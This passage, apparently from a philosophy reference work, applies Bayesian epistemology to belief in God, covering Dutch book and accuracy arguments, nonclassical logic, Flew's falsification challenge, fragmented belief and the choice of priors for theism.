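The conflict arises only if Ruth's evidence supports Christianity to degree 0.4 and theism to degree 0.3. But any evidence supports the claim that God exists at least as strongly as it supports the claim that God exists and became incarnate in Jesus. This does assume a consequence of the probability axioms, but one that few people on either side of the debate about God would want to deny.

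Graham Oddie objects that some falsehoods are nearer the truth than others, and that the Brier score ignores this. His example is the number of stars on the flag of Suriname, but the number of gods works too. Suppose there is exactly one God. Someone who is certain that there are two seems nearer the truth than someone who divides her confidence equally between two and three. Yet over the hypotheses of one, two and three gods, the first person's Brier score is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which is worse than the second's, 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Oddie may be right that the Brier score misses something of value here, but the same problem arises with the flag, so it is not specific to theology.

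Ben Levinstein raises an objection that has more force for religion. How much it matters to be right about something can depend on what is true. Propositions about a stranger's welfare matter little to you unless you meet the stranger and fall in love. Similarly, being right about Christianity might matter much more if Christianity is true. Suppose Ruth therefore counts her squared error about Christianity double in that case. Her total if Christianity is true is then 1.21, compared with 1.27 for credences of 0.35 and 0.35. No other pair beats hers in all three cases, so the dominance argument no longer applies to her.

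However, this way of scoring is not strictly proper. Someone with credence 0.4 in Christianity would expect to score best by raising it to about 0.57, without any new evidence. Much like Pascal's wager, the weights reward confidence in whatever would be important if true. But caring more about a question doesn't bring a person closer to the answer.

The dominance argument also assumes that a person's credences do not affect what is true. Some believers think that God answers only confident prayers. If so, a woman's credence that God will heal her may help bring about the healing, and she cannot compare credences while holding the facts fixed. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the dominance rule needs restricting in such cases. The restricted rule would not apply to her credence about healing, or to an athlete's credence that she will win if her confidence helps her win. It would still apply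 to credence in theism, since nobody thinks that God's existence depends on a person's credence.

### When a sentence may be neither true nor false

All these arguments use classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. Some philosophers doubt that this is so for every subject, because of borderline colours, paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true", or the view that there is no truth beyond what we could in principle discover. Someone who has such doubts about theology may reject the usual probability axioms, and it matters what would replace them.

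Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, works out an answer for intuitionistic logic, which does not treat "A or not-A" as a logical truth. His version of the addition rule is

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

A person may then have credence 0.2 in theism, 0.1 in atheism and only 0.3 in "God exists or God does not". The system suits someone who has little evidence either way and does not want a low credence in theism to commit her to a high credence in atheism. Weatherson supports it with a betting argument in which a ticket pays only when its proposition becomes known. The system therefore also suits people who, like de Finetti, connect probability with verification.

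The new rules still forbid a credence of 0.6 in both theism and its denial. A contradiction has credence 0, so "God exists or God does not" would need a credence of 1.2, which is impossible. A proposition cannot have a higher credence than one it entails, so Ruth must still change her mind. Weatherson defines conditional credence as before.

Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, shows how to extend the accuracy argument to many other logics. The argument needs an ideal credence for each status a sentence can have, which is the credence an all-knowing person would give it. Suppose theism might be true, false or neither, and the ideal credence in a sentence that is neither is 0. If a woman has credence 0.2 in theism and 0.1 in its denial, credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would be more accurate than hers in both cases that classical logic allows. In the third case, where both ideal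 credences are 0, her inaccuracy score is 0.05 and the score for 0.55 and 0.45 is 0.505, so those credences no longer dominate hers. But two credences of 0.6 still do worse than two of 0.5 in all three cases. In general, credences are undominated only if they are weighted averages of the ideal credences in the various possibilities.

Other choices relax different rules. If some contradictions about God could be true, so that an all-knowing person would be certain of both a doctrine and its denial, then a credence of 0.6 in each would be permissible. Conditionalization carries over, although it can behave strangely when the evidence is only half true. This does not help Hannah, because the result of a prayer trial is plainly true or false.

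Doubts about whether theological sentences are true or false therefore lead in most cases to somewhat looser rules, which also apply to any other sentences of the same kind. Exempting theological sentences entirely requires the stronger claim that no credence in them is ideal, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin says about paradoxical sentences. If this is also true of "God exists", perhaps because religious sentences do not state facts, then there is no ideal for a credence in theism to be close to, and the accuracy arguments do not apply. This exemption is defensible, but anyone who accepts it can no longer call theism either probable or improbable.

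## Can belief about God be kept apart from other beliefs?

Someone could accept the Bayesian rules for every subject except God, updating normally on medicine, history and the weather while leaving their credence in theism unchanged. Hannah has such a policy, since she plans to keep her credence in theism at 0.5 whatever a prayer trial finds. The bookmaker exploited her by trading tickets on God's existence, and she could reply that a ticket nobody will ever cash has no fair price. But if there are two trials, he can exploit her without any bet on God.

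The two-trial bets, the calculations about them and the general argument drawn from them are this reference's own, and they use only the rules of probability and David Lewis's betting strategy. The numbers in the later examples are also its own.

### Two trials and no bets on God

Two hospitals run separate prayer trials. Let E1 be the proposition that the first trial finds a benefit, and E2 the proposition that the second does. As before, Hannah gives each a probability of 0.8 if God exists and 0.2 if not. She also thinks the results are independent given either hypothesis, so if she knew whether God exists, learning the result of one trial would not change her probabilities for the other.

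Before any results, her credence that both trials will find a benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34. Her credence that the first will find one is 0.5, so her credence that the second will, given that the first does, is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. A benefit in the first trial raises her credence in a benefit in the second only because it raises her credence that God exists.

Suppose the first trial finds a benefit. Someone who conditionalized would raise their credence in theism to 0.8 and give E2 a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Hannah keeps her credence in theism at 0.5. If she predicts E2 from that credence, she gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

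A bookmaker who knows her plan can build a diachronic Dutch book from the gap of 0.18.

- Before either result, he sells her a $1 bet on E2 for $0.68, with a refund if E1 is false.
- Also before either result, he sells her a side bet for $0.09 that returns $0.18 if E1 is true.
- If E1 is true, he then buys a $1 bet on E2 from her for $0.50.

| What the trials find | Conditional bet on E2 | Sale of a bet on E2 | Side bet on E1 | Total |
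|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit in both | +$0.32 | −$0.50 | +$0.09 | −$0.09 |
| Benefit in the first only | −$0.68 | +$0.50 | +$0.09 | −$0.09 |
| No benefit in the first | $0 | no sale | −$0.09 | −$0.09 |

Hannah loses $0.09 in every case, and the hospitals' reports settle every bet. Even de Finetti would have had no objection to these bets.

The policy also makes Hannah bad at predicting hospital trials. If ten trials in a row found a benefit, she would still give the eleventh a 0.5 probability of finding one, as if the trials were tosses of a fair coin. Someone who conditionalized would give it almost 0.8. Hannah meant to exempt only her belief about God from updating, but she now ignores medical results when she predicts other medical results.

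### Keeping both the prediction and the credence

Hannah could answer that she never intended to predict trials from her fixed credence in God. After a benefit in the first trial, she could give E2 a probability of 0.68, as she had expected to, and still keep theism at 0.5. Her prices for bets on the trials would then match a conditionalizer's, and no bookmaker could use those bets to guarantee her a loss.

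Her credences still have to be consistent. Let a be the probability she now gives a second benefit if God exists, and b the probability she gives it if God does not exist. Her credence in E2 is 0.5a + 0.5b, and for this to equal 0.68, a and b must add up to 1.36. She started with a at 0.8 and b at 0.2. If she keeps a at 0.8, b must rise to 0.56. Even if she raises a to 1, b must be 0.36, so she has to change her mind about what to expect in a world without God.

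If the first trial finds no benefit, she has to change what she expects from God instead. Her credence in E2 given not-E1 is 0.32, so a and b must now add up to 0.64. If she leaves b at 0.2, a falls from 0.8 to 0.44. Suppose that more trials find nothing, and that she always predicts the next result as a conditionalizer would, keeps theism at 0.5 and leaves b at 0.2. The probability of a benefit if God exists then has to fall as follows:

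| Failed trials so far | Credence in a benefit next time | Probability of a benefit if God exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.205 |

After four failed trials, Hannah is as confident of theism as she was at the start. But the God she now believes in would make almost no difference to whether a trial finds a benefit. The probability of that is 0.205 if this God exists and 0.2 if there is no God.

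People can have good reasons to revise what they expect of God. For example, a failed trial might lead someone to think that God dislikes being tested. But Hannah said that the two results were independent given theism, so by her own account a failure in the first trial is no evidence about what God would do in the second. Her only reason for the change is that it keeps her credence at 0.5.

### Flew's gardener

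The English philosopher Antony Flew described this kind of retreat in a short paper. He recalls in *Theology & Falsification* that the paper first appeared in 1950 in an Oxford undergraduate journal and grew out of a talk to a discussion club that C. S. Lewis had founded. It has been reprinted at least forty times since 1955.

Flew tells a story, adapted from the philosopher John Wisdom, about two explorers who find a jungle clearing with flowers and weeds. One of them says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but find nobody. The believer concludes that the gardener is invisible, intangible and has no scent. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

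Flew thought that believers often treat statements about God in the same way. They say that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child dies of cancer and God does nothing visible to help, they add that God's love is "not a merely human love". Flew called the result "death by a thousand qualifications". He argued that to assert something is to deny that it is false, so a statement that denies nothing asserts nothing. He ended by asking what would have to happen to disprove God's love or existence.

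The calculation shows Hannah's theism dying this kind of death. At the start it implied that a run of failed trials was improbable, and after four failures it hardly implies this at all. But the calculation also shows that Flew asked for more than he needed. A believer only has to name something that is less probable if God exists than if not, rather than something that would disprove God's existence. By the goose principle, anyone who counts a successful prayer trial as evidence for God has already done this.

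Not every qualification empties a hypothesis of content. Suppose Hannah had divided her credence of 0.5 in theism equally between a God who helps in trials, which makes the probability of a benefit 0.8, and a God who never does, which makes it 0.2. After one failed trial, conditionalization raises her credence in the God who never helps from 0.25 to about 0.31 and lowers her credence in theism as a whole from 0.5 to about 0.38. However many trials fail, her credence in theism never drops below one third. She has moved towards a more modest theism and become less confident in theism overall, whereas the believer in the parable is as sure of the invisible gardener as he was of the ordinary one.

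### Replies to Flew

R. M. Hare and Basil Mitchell each replied to the paper in a symposium, *Theology & Falsification* by Flew, Hare and Mitchell (1971). Mitchell denied that believers let nothing count against God. He argued that pain does count against the claim that God loves us, which is why theologians struggle with the problem of evil, but that believers refuse to let it count *decisively*. In his own parable, a member of the resistance in an occupied country spends a night talking to a stranger who says he is secretly in command of the resistance, and is completely convinced. Later he sometimes sees the Stranger helping the resistance and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy, but he still believes the Stranger is on his side.

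This can be good Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that after their conversation the partisan's credence is 0.99, and that each sighting in police uniform is half as likely if the Stranger is on his side as if he is not. If the sightings are independent given either hypothesis, his credence is still about 0.61 after six of them, but about 0.44 after seven. Mitchell said that nobody could tell in advance how long the partisan could hold out without becoming silly, since it depends on how strong his first impression was. With a prior and a likelihood, one can at least estimate it. However, Mitchell also said that faith prevents a Christian from treating God's love as a provisional hypothesis, to be discarded if experience counts against it. If he means that the partisan's credence should stay at 0.99 although the sightings count against it, the partisan has the same problem as Hannah.

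Mitchell defended the view that religious statements are assertions, but Hare gave it up. He agreed that Flew had won if they are assertions, and suggested that they instead express a "blik", his word for a basic attitude to the world that no evidence can overturn. One of his examples is a lunatic who is convinced that all university dons want to murder him and who takes every friendly don as proof of their cunning. Another is a person who has lost the normal blik about steel and would never travel by car, because no number of safe journeys will convince him that the steering is reliable.

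The car example works against Hare. Someone who refuses to get into a car because the steering may fail expects failures to be more common than other people do. Each safe journey is some evidence against that expectation, even though, as Hare says, it is compatible with it. *Flew's Response to Hare* makes a different objection, that bliks could not serve the purpose that religious statements do. If "you ought because it is God's will" means only "you ought", then the person who says it claims to give a reason but gives none, which Flew compared to writing a dud cheque.

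Many readers took Flew to be saying that unfalsifiable statements are meaningless. Internet Infidels' *The Presumption of Atheism Revisited* (2020) quotes his 1985 denial, in which he said he had been challenging believers to make clear what they were asserting, not proposing a general theory of meaning. The article still questions his reasoning. Every statement is equivalent to the denial of its own denial, but it does not follow that anyone who understands a statement can say what would show it to be false. This objection seems right, but the argument from the two trials does not depend on Flew's conclusion. A hypothesis that makes no difference to any observation may be meaningful and even true, but no observation gives a reason to change one's credence in it.

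### Idle or spreading

Hannah's case illustrates a general choice. Her credence in any future observation depends on her credence in theism and on how probable the observation is if God exists and if God does not exist.

If every observation is equally probable whether or not God exists, conditionalization never changes a person's credence in theism. An exemption from conditionalization then makes no difference, because someone who follows the rule will keep the same credence as someone who claims the exemption.

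If some observations are more probable if God exists than if not, conditionalization will change a person's credence in God when they occur. Suppose she refuses to change it, and a later observation, E2, also depends on whether God exists. Unless the effects happen to cancel, she has two coherent options. She can keep the likelihoods and accept worse predictions, so that the exemption spreads to medicine or whatever else E2 concerns. Or she can keep the predictions and change the likelihoods, so that "theism" or "atheism" no longer implies what she took it to imply. If she changes neither, she breaks the addition rule. With theism at 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, her credence is 0.4 in "E2 and God exists" and 0.1 in "E2 and God does not exist". These add up to 0.5, but her credence in E2 is 0.68.

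She could avoid this choice by not assigning a probability to theism. In *I disagree with Tyler Cowen regarding a so-called lack of Bayesianism*, the statistician Andrew Gelman explains that he does not give his statistical models probabilities. He reasons as if a model were true and revises or drops it when its predictions fail, and he thinks much non-fundamentalist religious belief is similar. A believer of this kind has no credence to protect from updating, but she still leaves her belief open to evidence.

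### Deism

Deism, the view that God created the universe and does not intervene in it, has no use for an exemption, though it looks like a better candidate for one. A God who never intervenes would not affect prayer trials, so a deist can assign the same probability to a benefit from prayer whether or not this God exists. She can then conditionalize on the results without changing her belief about God.

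Most arguments for deism, however, start from the order of the universe or the existence of life, and so assume that God makes some observable facts more probable. The philosopher George Schlesinger took a similar view of theism. According to Internet Infidels' *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis*, which criticises his arguments, he thought theism was a metaphysical hypothesis that future observations would neither support nor undermine, but that known facts could support it. He argued that if an all-powerful being wants there to be creatures capable of responding to God, such creatures are certain to exist, but without such a being their existence is less than certain. He also listed objections to this comparison, including that nobody has experience of the universes that might have existed instead, so nobody has a basis for the probabilities.

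If Schlesinger is right about theism, the two-trial argument has a gap, because there is a first observation but no second one to predict. Someone could agree that the existence of life favours God, refuse to raise her credence, and never make a worse prediction as a result. No bookmaker could exploit her using only bets on observable events. The case against her would rest on the accuracy arguments, which do not depend on observable events. She would also have to reconstruct what her credence should have been before she took the existence of life into account.

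The gap is probably small. Schlesinger claimed that any argument now available about God could have been made 300 years ago, but the fine-tuning argument uses constants that physicists had not yet measured then. If someone thinks a creator would make life-permitting constants more probable, learning that one constant falls within a narrow life-permitting range should usually make her more confident that the next one will too. If she keeps her credence in deism fixed, she faces Hannah's choice again, this time with predictions about physics.

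### Separate maps

So far the argument has assumed that a person has one set of credences for all purposes, but people often don't. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, discusses an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis did not act as if he believed something impossible about the town. Egan suggests that he had two maps, each consistent on its own, and used one on the street and the other by the railway. On this view, a person can have several sets of credences, and new evidence may change some and leave others as they were.

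Religious belief may often work this way. Suppose Hannah uses one set of credences in the hospital and another in church. In the hospital she conditionalizes on the first trial, so her credence in theism there is 0.8 and she gives the second trial a 0.68 chance of finding a benefit. In church her credence in theism is still 0.5. She has no policy of ignoring evidence, but she hasn't updated the credences she uses in church on the trial result.

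As long as her church map says nothing about hospitals, the bookmaker cannot exploit her with bets on trials. But if she is asked in church about the second trial and answers 0.5, he can buy a $1 bet on E2 from her for $0.50 and sell it back to her at the hospital for $0.68. She loses $0.18 whatever the trial finds. This kind of overlap is common. Van Leeuwen, in *Group identity and the willful subversion of rationality*, quotes the philosopher Helen De Cruz, who points out that beliefs about the second coming lead some American evangelicals to welcome a climate catastrophe as a sign of the end times. Van Leeuwen thinks people usually keep religious attitudes in a separate compartment, but he agrees that they often do not.

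It can sometimes be sensible to keep some beliefs apart from others. Egan argues that if some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, it may be better to confine them than to let them affect the rest. He imagines a student who leaves a philosophy class convinced that there is no causation. She might do well to use this belief only in the seminar room and rely on her ordinary beliefs when she plays billiards. But confining a suspect belief only protects a person's other beliefs from it. It gives a believer no reason to think that her credence in God is well supported, and an atheist could just as well confine doubts about atheism.

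Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, adapt decision theory to people with fragmented beliefs. Each person has several sets of credences, each coherent in itself, and uses different sets in different situations. In one of their examples, a crossword solver knows the word "dreamt" but cannot think of a word ending in "mt". Nobody would call her irrational for that. But Elga and Rayo hold that rationality often requires ordinary people to think in ways that bring their separate sets together. Hannah is like the crossword solver until somebody points out that she gave the same trial two different probabilities. If she then keeps both on purpose, she can no longer excuse herself by saying she failed to make the connection. Flew ended his response to Hare by wondering whether some religious intellectuals do something like this, and used George Orwell's word for it,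 "doublethink".

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that belief fragments, as philosophers commonly describe them, are not psychologically real. If so, Hannah's two answers need some other explanation, and she cannot defend them by appealing to separate compartments.

A defender of separate compartments could instead say that no rules of rationality apply between fragments. Bendana (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, points out that a person's fragments could then be inconsistent to any degree without irrationality, though he also finds some examples of rules between fragments compelling. Without such rules, Hannah could rationally keep 0.5 in church and 0.8 at the hospital, and Lewis could rationally have kept both his maps of Princeton.

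## What prior probability can the existence of God have?

Hannah began with a credence of 0.5 in theism, and every calculation about her depended on that number. Someone might object that no credence strictly between 0 and 1 is permissible, because God exists necessarily or not at all. Someone else might object that any credence is permissible, which would make Hannah's starting point and everything she concluded from it arbitrary.

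### If God exists necessarily or not at all

Many theists believe that God could not have failed to exist, just as 7 could not have failed to be prime. Philosophers express this idea with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A proposition is possible if it is true in at least one world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. Let N be the proposition that in every possible world there is a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Almeida (2022), in *Evil is not evidence*, argues that a rational person cannot be undecided about N. In a simplified form, the argument is:

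1. Someone has a credence above 0 in N.
2. Impossible propositions have probability 0, so N must be possible.
3. If N is possible, then N is true in every possible world.
4. Propositions that are true in every possible world have probability 1.
5. So the person's credence in N must be 1.

The third step depends on S5, the standard system for reasoning about this kind of necessity. In S5, every world is possible relative to every other. So if N is true in one world, God exists in every world possible relative to it, which is every world. A parallel argument starts from a credence above 0 in not-N and ends with a credence of 1 in not-N. A person who gives N and not-N 0.5 each therefore contradicts herself, because the two arguments commit her to a credence of 1 in both.

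Almeida concludes that nothing can be evidence for or against such a God, except in a trivial sense. If N is true, every fact entails it, including earthquakes, genocides and Hume's scratching his finger. If N is false, every fact entails that it is false, including the greatest goods. Nobody could tell whether a fact is evidence for or against God's existence without already knowing whether God exists.

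A critic could give up S5, but Almeida finds the results of weaker systems just as untenable. In S4, the slightest evidence against N would guarantee that N is false. In another system weaker than S5, God could lose or acquire any essential property, such as perfect goodness.

A critic could also give up N. Swinburne holds that God is eternal and depends on nothing else, but that there is no contradiction in saying that God does not exist. Huemer thinks the idea of a person who could not have failed to exist is nonsensical, and would leave necessary existence out of the definition of God. Hannah's theism, G, doesn't include it either, so Almeida's argument does not stop her from being undecided about G. But many theists who regard God as necessary also discuss evidence for and against God, so the argument needs a direct answer.

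### Credences about mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is also either necessarily true or necessarily false. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had found every step valid.

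Before then, mathematicians had good reason to think that the hypothesis was probably true, since computers had tested trillions of cases without finding an exception. If the argument about N were sound, it would have been irrational to have a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis, and the trillions of cases would have given it no support. This is very hard to believe, which suggests that something is wrong with the argument.

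In *Evil is still evidence*, a reply to Almeida, Bass (2023) gives the example of the trillionth digit of pi. The rules of geometry entail what that digit is, but someone who has not looked it up should still have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 3. Bass predicts that, over many randomly chosen digits, people who bet at 0.1 will do better than people who bet at 0 or 1. A credence of 0.1 also does better on the Brier score, where lower is better. Assigning 0.1 to each of the ten digits is certain to score 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. Certainty in one digit scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, so someone who thinks the digits equally likely expects it to score 1.8.

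Bass accepts Almeida's derivations in S5 but not the accompanying account of evidence. An entailment limits a person's credences only if she knows about it. The second step of the argument fails for the same reason. If the trillionth digit of pi is not a 3, then it cannot be a 3, but a person who doesn't know this has no reason to lower her credence to 0. Her credence of 0.1 means that she has not ruled out a 3, and she need not think that pi could have been different.

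If the argument worked for God, it would be hard to keep it from applying to other cases. Astronomers discovered by observation that the evening star and the morning star are the same planet, and many philosophers hold that such an identity is necessary if it is true. A defender could answer that Venus might never have existed, whereas N concerns a being who exists in every world. But Bass also considers his dog, Tilly. If Tilly is a dog, then it is possible that she is a dog, and in S5 whatever is possible is necessarily possible. If no evidence can bear on necessary truths, then looking at Tilly cannot help establish that she is necessarily possibly a dog. But if she is not necessarily possibly a dog, then she is not a dog. The same reasoning would make every ordinary fact doubtful.

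Bass proposes that we ask instead how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. Suppose that nobody has ever seen Superman and Clark Kent in the same room. This would be more surprising if they were two men than if they were one, so it favours the claim that they are the same man, which is necessary if true. In another of his examples, philosophers examine a purported proof of God's existence for a century and find no mistake. This would be more likely if the proof were sound, so it would support theism. If they then found a mistake, that support would disappear. These comparisons make sense as long as a person's credence in each hypothesis is above 0.

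### Which possibilities count

The fourth step of the argument depends on a version of the probability axioms in which every necessary truth has probability 1. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* traces the choice between versions to the meaning of "guaranteed" in "a guaranteed loss". George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, so on the usual view of names there is no possible world in which Orwell existed and was not Blair. Someone who has never heard this may have a credence of 0.6 that Orwell was Blair, and sell for $0.60 a ticket that pays $1 if he was. She has accepted a Dutch book if "guaranteed" means "in every possible world", but not if it means "in every case that she cannot rule out".

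The paper finds problems with every way of choosing between such readings, and concludes that neither betting nor accuracy arguments can justify any rule of rationality. That would be a serious problem for Bayesians on every subject. But we have good reason to prefer the second reading, Hacking's proposal to count only the possibilities that a person has not yet ruled out. Pettigrew argues that being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources and from a limited point of view. A person who cannot see that another option is better in every possible world is unlucky or badly informed, not irrational.

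Hacking applied the proposal to the Dutch book argument in 1967, and Pettigrew extends it to cover how people learn logical truths. On his account, learning a logical truth works the same way as learning an ordinary fact, because both rule out possibilities. An agnostic can therefore grow more confident that God exists as she checks the steps of a proof, or less confident when she finds a gap in it. Daniel Garber used a similar approach in 1983 to explain how facts that scientists already know can support a new theory. Astronomers already knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit, but Einstein learned something when he worked out that general relativity predicts it.

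Pettigrew still thinks that a being with unlimited memory and computing power should be certain of every logical truth, and that some people deserve criticism for ignorance they could easily have remedied. If reason alone can settle whether God exists, an ideal reasoner would have a credence of 0 or 1. An ideal reasoner would also have known in 1859 whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, but it doesn't follow that human mathematicians should have guessed the answer.

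### Priors that no evidence can move

Some people do have a credence of exactly 1 in God, and the rules allow it. With a prior of 1, Bayes' theorem gives

P(G | E) = P(E | G) × 1 / [P(E | G) × 1 + P(E | not-G) × 0] = 1,

provided that P(E | G) is above 0. The evidence cancels out. This is very different from having a high credence. Someone with a prior of 0.999999 has odds of about a million to one. Six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if there is no God, would bring her down to 0.5. No number of them would move a person whose prior is 1, just as nothing raises a prior of 0.

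The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended assigning probabilities of 0 and 1 only to matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter begging the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Some believers who say they are certain do not actually break the rule. If a believer's confidence falls even slightly when she thinks about the suffering of children, her credence was below 1 beforehand.

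### Unwin's 67 per cent

If credences between 0 and 1 are allowed, the question of which one to start with remains. Stephen Unwin, a risk analyst, started at 50% in his book *The Probability of God*, because he saw no reason to favour either side. He then rated six kinds of evidence on a five-point scale of Bayes factors (10, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1), treated them as independent, and updated on them one at a time. Thomas, in *Book Review*, a post on a Harvard statistics blog, sets out the steps:

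| Evidence | Bayes factor for God | Probability of God afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise goodness | 10 | 91% |
| People do evil | 0.5 | 83% |
| Nature causes suffering | 0.1 | 33% |
| Miracles within nature, such as answered prayers | 2 | 50% |
| Miracles that science cannot explain | 1 | 50% |
| Religious experiences | 2 | 67% |

The six factors multiply to 2, so the evidence only doubles the odds. A prior of 10% would have risen to 18%, and a prior of 75% to 86%. Unwin admits the result is very sensitive to the prior, and Thomas says the choice of 50% fails any reasonable test of sensitivity.

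The result is just as sensitive to the other numbers. Suppose an atheist accepts Unwin's prior but thinks people would recognise goodness whether or not God exists. The first factor then falls from 10 to 1, the total becomes 0.2, and the answer drops from 67% to 17%. This has about the same effect as lowering the prior from 50% to 10%. Anyone who rejects the calculation because its prior is arbitrary should also ask where the 10 came from. A vaguer argument from goodness would leave both the prior and the strength of the evidence unexplained.

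### Does simplicity fix the prior?

Unwin's 50% relies on the principle of indifference, under which hypotheses deserve equal probability if there is no reason to prefer one of them. The results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing more about them. The probability that a cube's side is under 1 cm is 0.5 if we spread our credence evenly over lengths, 0.25 if we spread it over the areas of the faces, and 0.125 if we spread it over volumes. Likewise, theism gets 1/2 if the options are "God" and "no God", but no more than 1/3 if they are "no god", "one god" and "several gods". Miller (2018), who thinks theism is a simple hypothesis, adds in the survey *The intrinsic probability of theism* that theism and atheism are not symmetrical anyway, because atheism posits fewer things.

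Swinburne argues that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors, and that theism is very simple because it posits one being of a familiar kind, a person. He also argues that God's power, knowledge and goodness have no limits, and that an unlimited amount is simpler than a particular large one, much as scientists would rather suppose that something moves infinitely fast than at an arbitrary speed if the data fit both. He thinks that perfect knowledge and goodness more or less follow from unlimited power, which would leave theism with a single basic property.

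Critics have attacked each part of this. Richard Dawkins argues that a mind with God's abilities would have to be extraordinarily complex. Miller answers that the complexity of a brain is at least partly physical, and that a simple theory can describe a complex thing, though he grants that a mind may have many parts. Other critics say that a person without a body is a new kind of thing. Miller replies that, before any evidence, every kind of thing is new. Mark Wynn points out that unlimited power, knowledge and goodness are one of a huge number of possible combinations. Huemer's suggestion that unlimited power may be impossible would be a more serious objection, if correct. Things can move at any finite speed, he notes, but nothing could move infinitely fast, because there is nowhere it could be after one second. Perhaps power, likewise, can always be greater but never infinite.

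The philosopher Paul Draper accepts that simplicity matters but thinks it gives theism a low prior. As Miller reports, Draper compares the view that mind is the source of everything physical with the view that matter is the source of everything mental. He considers them equally simple, and they cannot both be true, so neither can have a prior above 0.5. Theism adds to the first view that the source is a single being, is a person, and has unlimited power, knowledge and goodness. If each of the three additions has an even chance given the ones before it, the prior of theism is at most 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. Christianity also adds the incarnation and the resurrection, so its prior must be lower still.

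Physicists also rely on simplicity. A theory on which gravity works as Einstein said until 2050 and then reverses fits every observation so far as well as Einstein's does, but physicists reject it because it is needlessly complicated. Unlike theologians, they share a mathematical language in which they can count the adjustable numbers in an equation. Simplicity can also be measured by the length of a computer program, but Miller doubts that anyone could objectively translate "God exists" into code, or the hypothesis that one man committed all the Whitechapel murders. Priors for theism are therefore more open to dispute than priors for equations, but about as open as many priors for historical hypotheses.

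### Can we compare worldviews without priors?

The atheist philosopher Graham Oppy wants to avoid priors. His own worldview is naturalism, the view that there is nothing beyond the natural world. In *Conflict*, a short piece for the Evangelical Philosophical Society (EPS), he argues that a neutral comparison of naturalism with Christianity cannot be Bayesian, because of "crippling theoretical problems" such as the role of priors. He proposes that we compare worldviews by how much they are committed to and by how widely and deeply they explain things. There is no general method for trading these off, but if one worldview's commitments are only a part of another's, and the other never explains anything better, the first wins. Oppy thinks naturalism beats Christianity in this way. Timothy McGrew prefers a Bayesian comparison and thinks Christianity wins it.

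Oppy's clear case needs some interpretation. He describes worldviews as maximal consistent theories, which include, for every proposition, either it or its denial. No such theory can be a mere part of another, and naturalism, on which there is no God, is not part of Christianity. So the "commitments" he counts must be the things that exist according to a worldview. The rule is then a preference for theories that posit fewer things, which is one of the considerations Swinburne uses to set priors. In Bayesian terms, if naturalism has the higher prior and makes the evidence at least as probable, it also has the higher posterior. This requires no exact numbers, only a judgement, which Oppy has made, about which prior is higher.

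Other methods of inference face the same problem. Miller gives the example of seeing five red cars in a row. The next car isn't certain to be red, and to estimate its chance of being red, we need a prior idea of how common red cars are. Anyone who has both a final opinion about God and a view about the strength of the evidence is also committed to a prior. Suppose a man is 90% confident that there is no God, and thinks that the evidence as a whole is four times as likely if there is one. His odds on God are now 1:9, so before the evidence they were 1:36, a prior of about 3%. If he calls that prior arbitrary, he must, to be consistent, say the same of his current 10%.

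### Norton and neutral evidence

The philosopher of science John Norton has a more general objection. In *Why Not Bayes*, he grants that probabilities are an excellent tool in many fields but argues that no system for reasoning beyond the evidence can apply to every subject. Such a system has to favour some consistent possibilities over others, so it works only where the facts happen to suit it. We can safely use probabilities when a physical theory supplies the chances, as with radioactive atoms, but when no facts supply them, the calculation produces unfounded conclusions.

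Norton's example is Peter van Inwagen's answer to the question of why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world has nothing in it, while infinitely many have something. If we spread our credence evenly over the worlds, the probability that there would be nothing is 0. Norton thinks nobody could learn something so important from so little, and that the even spread creates the conclusion.

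He thinks that no probability can express completely neutral evidence. Suppose that a person's evidence gives her no reason to favour any of "no god", "one god" and "several gods", or even to favour "one god or several" over "one god". She would then have to give all of these the same value, s. By the addition rule, "one god or several" should have the value s + s, so s must be 0. But then the values of the three hypotheses add up to 0, when they should add up to 1. So a credence of 0.5 in theism expresses the definite opinion that God's existence is exactly as probable as all the alternatives put together, and is not neutral.

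Norton is right about this, and it counts against Unwin's reason for starting at 50%. It is less clear that we should replace the probability axioms when the evidence is neutral. Under Norton's relation of "completely neutral support", theism has no more support than Christianity, even though Christianity entails theism and makes many further claims. His general argument also applies better to particular priors than to the axioms. The axioms alone don't favour any consistent possibility over another, so a person who expects gravity to reverse in 2050 can obey them. Her expectations are strange because of her prior. A Bayesian can therefore agree with Norton that facts about a subject should guide the choice of priors there, and still apply the axioms everywhere.

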